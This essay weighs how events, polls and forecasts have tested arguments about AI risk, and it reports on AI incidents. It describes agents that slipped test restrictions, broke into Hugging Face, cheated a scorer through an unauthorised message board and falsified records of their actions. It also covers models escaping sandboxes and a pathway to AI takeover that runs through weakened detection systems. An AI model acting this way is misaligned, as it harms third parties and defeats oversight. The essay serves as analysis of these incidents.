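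A published source doesn't guarantee that a story will be repeated accurately. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained a bad program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. The following year, a writer cited it as a network that had accidentally learned the wrong thing. The tank story changed in a similar way, but in this case Gwern could correct the error by checking the original paper.

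### Asking people which arguments move them

None of these histories includes a measurement of how persuasive the versions were. AI Impacts tried to measure this for the main arguments for AI risk and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It polled about 570 members of the American public over four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Each person estimated how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling the argument was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again.

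In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve kept them the same, although many of those who lowered theirs called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

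That effect is small and could be due to chance. Of 500 people, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If everyone who moved had chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, compared with about once in 80 times for the split in the first round. So the evidence that the counterarguments lowered people's estimates is stronger than the evidence that the arguments raised them, though this compares separate rounds, not randomly assigned groups.

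One of the eleven arguments was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, promising an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but then explained that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk, but they rated it the third most compelling. Every argument, including this one, averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, and explained this by saying that most people expect AI to have good effects.

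AI Impacts called the poll small and scrappy, with no careful analysis or error checking, and found many answers hard to explain except as random noise. People who chose their estimates from buttons marked with ranges gave much lower ones than the others. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

People seemed to respond to the content of the arguments. Those that AI Impacts had considered weakest did roughly worst at raising estimates. The arguments that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast, and they outperformed arguments about hostile new minds. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so two or three people changing their answers could reorder the list.

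The argument from expert opinion did worst, although AI Impacts remarked that it is the one people constantly use in public. If that result is right, people repeat the argument for some reason other than its power to persuade listeners. It may be easy to remember, or convincing to the people who repeat it. A commenter suggested that the argument may have done badly because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so some may have moved towards the experts' number.

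### New premises, same conclusion

If critics refute a premise and the conclusion doesn't change, listeners may suspect that the premise was never the real reason for it. Tom Adamczewski complained in 2019 that the premises of the case for AI risk had shifted while the conclusion stayed the same. For example, the idea of a machine that keeps redesigning itself is central to Bostrom's argument as Cegłowski summarises it, but it isn't one of the three claims into which Grace divided the usual case in 2022.

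Rationalisation and learning would both produce this pattern. People who already fear AI would replace every failed argument with a new one, and people who study a hard question for years often find they don't need a premise they once thought essential.

Both explanations are plausible for a small example in Lawsen's joke paper. He originally claimed that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of room to write down all the moves, which he calculated would happen at about seven discs. Commenters pointed out that he had misunderstood how models write their answers. The corrected figure was twelve or thirteen discs, but most models had already collapsed before nine. In the revised paper, he proposes that models choose to stop early, and adds that the "high-level conclusion remains unchanged".

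The conclusion had some support that didn't depend on the calculation, though this defence looks like an attempt to save it. The paper also quotes a model that broke off a solution "to avoid making this too long", and Lawsen had asked several models to write a program that solves the fifteen-disc puzzle. In a handful of trials, they nearly always succeeded. Hamilton made a similar claim about the drone, saying that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but then the experiment should not have persuaded anyone.

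Dated records of people's confidence would help to tell learning from rationalisation. Suppose one argument has raised a woman's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 30%. If the argument fails, her estimate should return to 5% and rise again only when she finds another good one. If it stays at 30%, that suggests it didn't depend on the argument. Over a longer period, some revisions should leave her less worried. If each of five revisions was equally likely to raise or lower her estimate, the chance that all five raised it is one in 32.

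It also matters when the new premise appeared. If she wrote it down while the old one still looked sound, she didn't invent it to save the conclusion. Her advice should also change with her reasons. Someone who expects a sudden leap in machine ability has to solve every problem beforehand, whereas someone who expects a gradual loss of control can watch for trouble and correct it. If she recommends the same projects after switching from one view to the other, her reasons probably have little to do with her recommendations. Sceptics should face the same tests, such as those who first dismiss the risk because human-level AI is centuries away and later because it would be easy to control.

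A group's arguments can change without any member changing theirs, because new people join with new reasons and some who relied on the old ones leave. Comparing what a movement published in 2005 with what it published in 2020 can't distinguish this turnover from many members each replacing one premise with another, so records of individuals are necessary.

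## Which AI arguments events have tested

In a 2016 talk posted on Idle Words, Cegłowski said AI risk could not be tested by experiment "given our current technology". Bostrom had listed six abilities a machine would need to take over the world, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. No machine had much of any of the six in 2016, so there was little to measure. By 2026 researchers had measured hacking, social manipulation and technology research in existing systems.

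Feedback can remove a false argument that people enjoy repeating, but only if the argument is specific enough for events to refute. If people drop only the arguments that events refute, vague ones will survive along with true ones. Eli Lifland made a similar point in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He helped write AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that offering specific hypotheses is useful even if any particular one is unlikely.

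Sceptics have made definite claims too. Cegłowski argued that a machine on a server could not act directly in the world and would have to talk to people to achieve its goals. In late 2025 the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that the best coding models seemed to struggle to produce anything beyond basic demos. Another sceptic posted *My AI Predictions for 2027* to have a public prediction to point to at Christmas 2027 if it proved right.

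| Claim | Side | Made in | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable systems will take harmful steps nobody asked for | Risk | 2014 or earlier | Happened |
| AI will progress at the pace of AI 2027 | Risk | 2025 | Slower in 2025; disputed for 2026 |
| A machine on a server must work through people | Sceptic | 2016 | Failed |
| Coding models struggle beyond basic demos | Sceptic | 2025 | Out of date, on company evidence |
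| Nothing particularly scary by the end of 2027 | Sceptic | 2025 | Depends on what counts as scary |
| Advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity | Risk | 2014 or earlier | Untested |

### Harmful steps nobody asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to cut them off from the internet, but the models got round the restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and referred to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

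OpenAI also let in investigators from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days there. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

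Cegłowski's joke about insecure webcams has held up better than his claim about servers, which failed here because the agents got into Hugging Face by exploiting security flaws and didn't have to persuade anyone.

Sceptics can fairly point out that OpenAI had asked the models to hack something, but it had asked them to break into particular test programs, not into another company. One agent's written reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. The test was also unusually hard. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answers by cheating, but reasoned that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so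 the attack gained them nothing.

The July event confirmed the risk claim, but it was a weak test. If July had been quiet, people who worry about AI could have said that the models were not capable enough yet. In 2022 Grace doubted that demand for useful machines would produce ruthless ones, a view that was easier for events to contradict. The agents in July tried many means, including an attack on another company. But a sceptic could still say that this came from how OpenAI trained one research model, and Anthropic's tests give that reply some support.

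Anthropic tested its recent models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These are the company's own figures, but they are evidence against the idea that models must overstep more as they become more capable.

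Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic says they had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September.

OpenAI also describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The argument that machines will seek power whatever their goals predicts this, but the July evidence covers only a few days and one setting. The group was also not very coherent, as some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause.

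### The record of forecasts

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo scored their own scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. They had expected the leading company's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion.

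The overall figure depends a good deal on how one combines the predictions. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the fifteen concern computing power. One measure was the length of programming task that AI can complete. Progress on it was 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the forecasters' model but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on their published graph, which contained an error, so a supporter and a critic could each quote a true number.

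People who expected faster progress did worse. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of scored forecasts, rates as mostly false. A programmer who offered to bet up to $100,000 that AI would reach human level by the end of that year was also wrong. These forecasters were mostly excited about AI, so their errors are evidence against a rapid timetable more than against the claim that AI is dangerous.

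Some worried researchers have guessed too low. METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

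Zvi thinks METR's result puts reality several months ahead of AI 2027, in which AI speeds up research on AI software 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The figures match partly by coincidence, because METR measured how fast scores rose for any reason. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would leave a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. Lorica adds that the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

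Outsiders can't check much of this. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers who accept the conclusion are mainly trusting METR, like the people who took an expert's word for the answer to the Linda puzzle.

Newport's remark described the coding models of late 2025 and was not a forecast, but people repeat such remarks long after they are made, and this one is now out of date. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents to build a prototype operating system in eight days, with hardware drivers, file storage and an installer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the models helped its engineers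 move software between systems in ways that would otherwise have been infeasible. This evidence comes from Anthropic, but even much less impressive results would go beyond a basic demo.

Newport also made the stronger claim that nobody knows how to make current AI systems capable of building "whole new, cutting-edge computer systems on their own". A prototype operating system is neither new in kind nor cutting-edge, and METR found that people still direct the research at Anthropic. According to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), Anthropic says Claude models write 90% of its code, but that doesn't show that they could do the job alone. Events have so far refuted only his weaker claim, and his conclusion rests on the stronger one.

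### What people did with the results

On 29 July, Fortune (2026) ran a section headed "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". It explained that OpenAI's agents were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers to their test. The reports of late August made that reading hard to defend, because agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack might be unauthorised, and most of those that joined it were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

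A commenter on an essay by one of the investigators offered a version of the idea that, unlike the earlier one, fits the facts. The commenter suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description. The system may just be trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator may be useful ways to do that. This version is also less comforting, because many AI risk arguments describe a machine that tries too hard to do the task it was given.

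Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on a 2021 post about what the world would look like by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of it, "He got it all right", then immediately corrects this by listing his misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. A discussion on Second Thoughts quotes an AI 2027 author conceding that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". Kokotajlo's main conclusions never depended on propaganda, so dropping that claim barely weakened his case.

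A randomised trial by METR changed the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research. In the trial, open-source programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools. The project acknowledges that its early 2025 estimate was too high because the trial had not yet come out. At the end of 2025 it expected powerful AI to arrive later than it had expected at the beginning of the year. If progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace, with an adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff, the leap to superintelligence would begin and end between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

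Lifland and Kokotajlo had published numbers beforehand and explained how they would adjust their forecast. They would compare reality with the scenario, estimate the relative speed, and move the forecast accordingly. This distinguishes them from a prophet who keeps moving the date of the apocalypse, though the two look similar from a distance. If progress stalled, the same rule would move their forecast decades later, but nobody has had occasion to see whether they would follow it that far.

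A commitment with a number in it can also leave room for argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in development. Six weeks later, METR's interval for the pace ran from 1.5 to 2.8, too wide to show whether it was above or below 2. People can also dispute what "sustained" and "AI-attributable" mean. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When Anthropic decided in November that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, Zvi objected more strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

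### "It is only hiding" and "it is only marketing"

Anthropic's newest models broke out of the weakened sandbox least often, but they also voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Someone who fears AI can argue that these models behaved well because they noticed the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be better at acting covertly, or at noticing tests, than the company believes.

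The July transcripts give this worry some basis. Agents deliberately falsified the record of what they were doing in more than 7% of those that METR and Redwood examined. The falsifications were small, obvious trials aimed at the automated scorer, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. So models can tamper with the evidence about their own behaviour, but a clean record doesn't show that a model has done so.

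Anyone who counts a breakout during a test as evidence that a model is dangerous should also count a clean result as some evidence that it is safe. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and she expects a dangerous model to break out 40% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. A breakout should raise her estimate to 77%, and a clean result should lower it to 21%. If she instead believes that a dangerous model would always recognise the test and act like a safe one, neither result should change her estimate, because both kinds of model would break out equally often.

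The sceptics' equivalent argument is that companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them sound powerful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that information about AI and its risks has come mainly from the companies, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. Soon after the listing, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its shares were up 8%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Share prices rise for many reasons, but investors evidently did not punish the company for being cautious.

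Marketing can't explain the break-in itself, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation. Commercial interest may still have affected how OpenAI described the event, since calling it a "warning shot" makes the company sound both powerful and candid. But a company's interest in selling AI is as much a reason to ignore its reassurances as its warnings.

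Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The rating was still "low" in November.

Some predictions are worded so that their writers can explain away a miss. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that nothing particularly scary will happen "beyond the kind of hype-driven scariness already present in 2025". Its writer could classify the July attack as hype or admit that it was scary, and the wording allows either. *AI 2027* had a smaller loophole. It predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but a footnote excluded anything a user had prompted. Then a chatbot called itself MechaHitler, partly on its own and partly because of users, and the authors listed it as only a potential counterexample.

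A safety researcher who is doubtful about language models defended Yudkowsky's position in a comment on Newport's post. He argued that if language models can't reach superintelligence, researchers will look for another method that can. This may well be true, but it means that no failure of existing systems could refute the claim that superintelligence is coming. The researcher made his own view easier to check by giving a probability of about 50% within twenty years. Benchmark results can also fail to settle a disagreement between well-informed people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* observes that one person may expect human-level AI later than another because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because he expects lower scores.

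### The last step

No event has tested whether AI would kill everyone or take permanent control. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) comes closest to claiming that one has. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote it in a personal capacity. She thinks that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

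In Cotra's account, the rest of the way begins with agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They would weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models. The company would hand over more and more of its work to them, until governments and armies also depended on AI and the agents could seize power. The events of July provided evidence about how many agents might cooperate and how far they might go to cheat, but none about whether a company would miss such an operation for months or keep handing over work. Cotra also says the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. She takes this as a reason to expect better-hidden attacks later, but it also means nobody has seen a sustained attempt to fool the people in charge.

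Confirming one step of a long argument raises the argument's probability less than it may seem to. Someone who gives each of five independent steps a 60% chance, and then becomes certain of one, should raise her estimate for the whole argument only from 8% to 13%. The estimate should rise further if the same evidence also makes other steps more likely, and Cotra and her critics disagree mainly about whether the evidence from July did that.

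The conclusion that AI is safe is just as hard to test. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* wrote that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned "until something goes properly wrong". Years without a disaster would be some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence about a machine much more capable than any people had used.

Researchers can still test some of the steps in between. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught them to misbehave. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. In late August, Cotra wrote that agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden operation within six months, or by the end of February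 2027. Because she forecast an ability, testing it would require a controlled experiment unless an agent tried it first.
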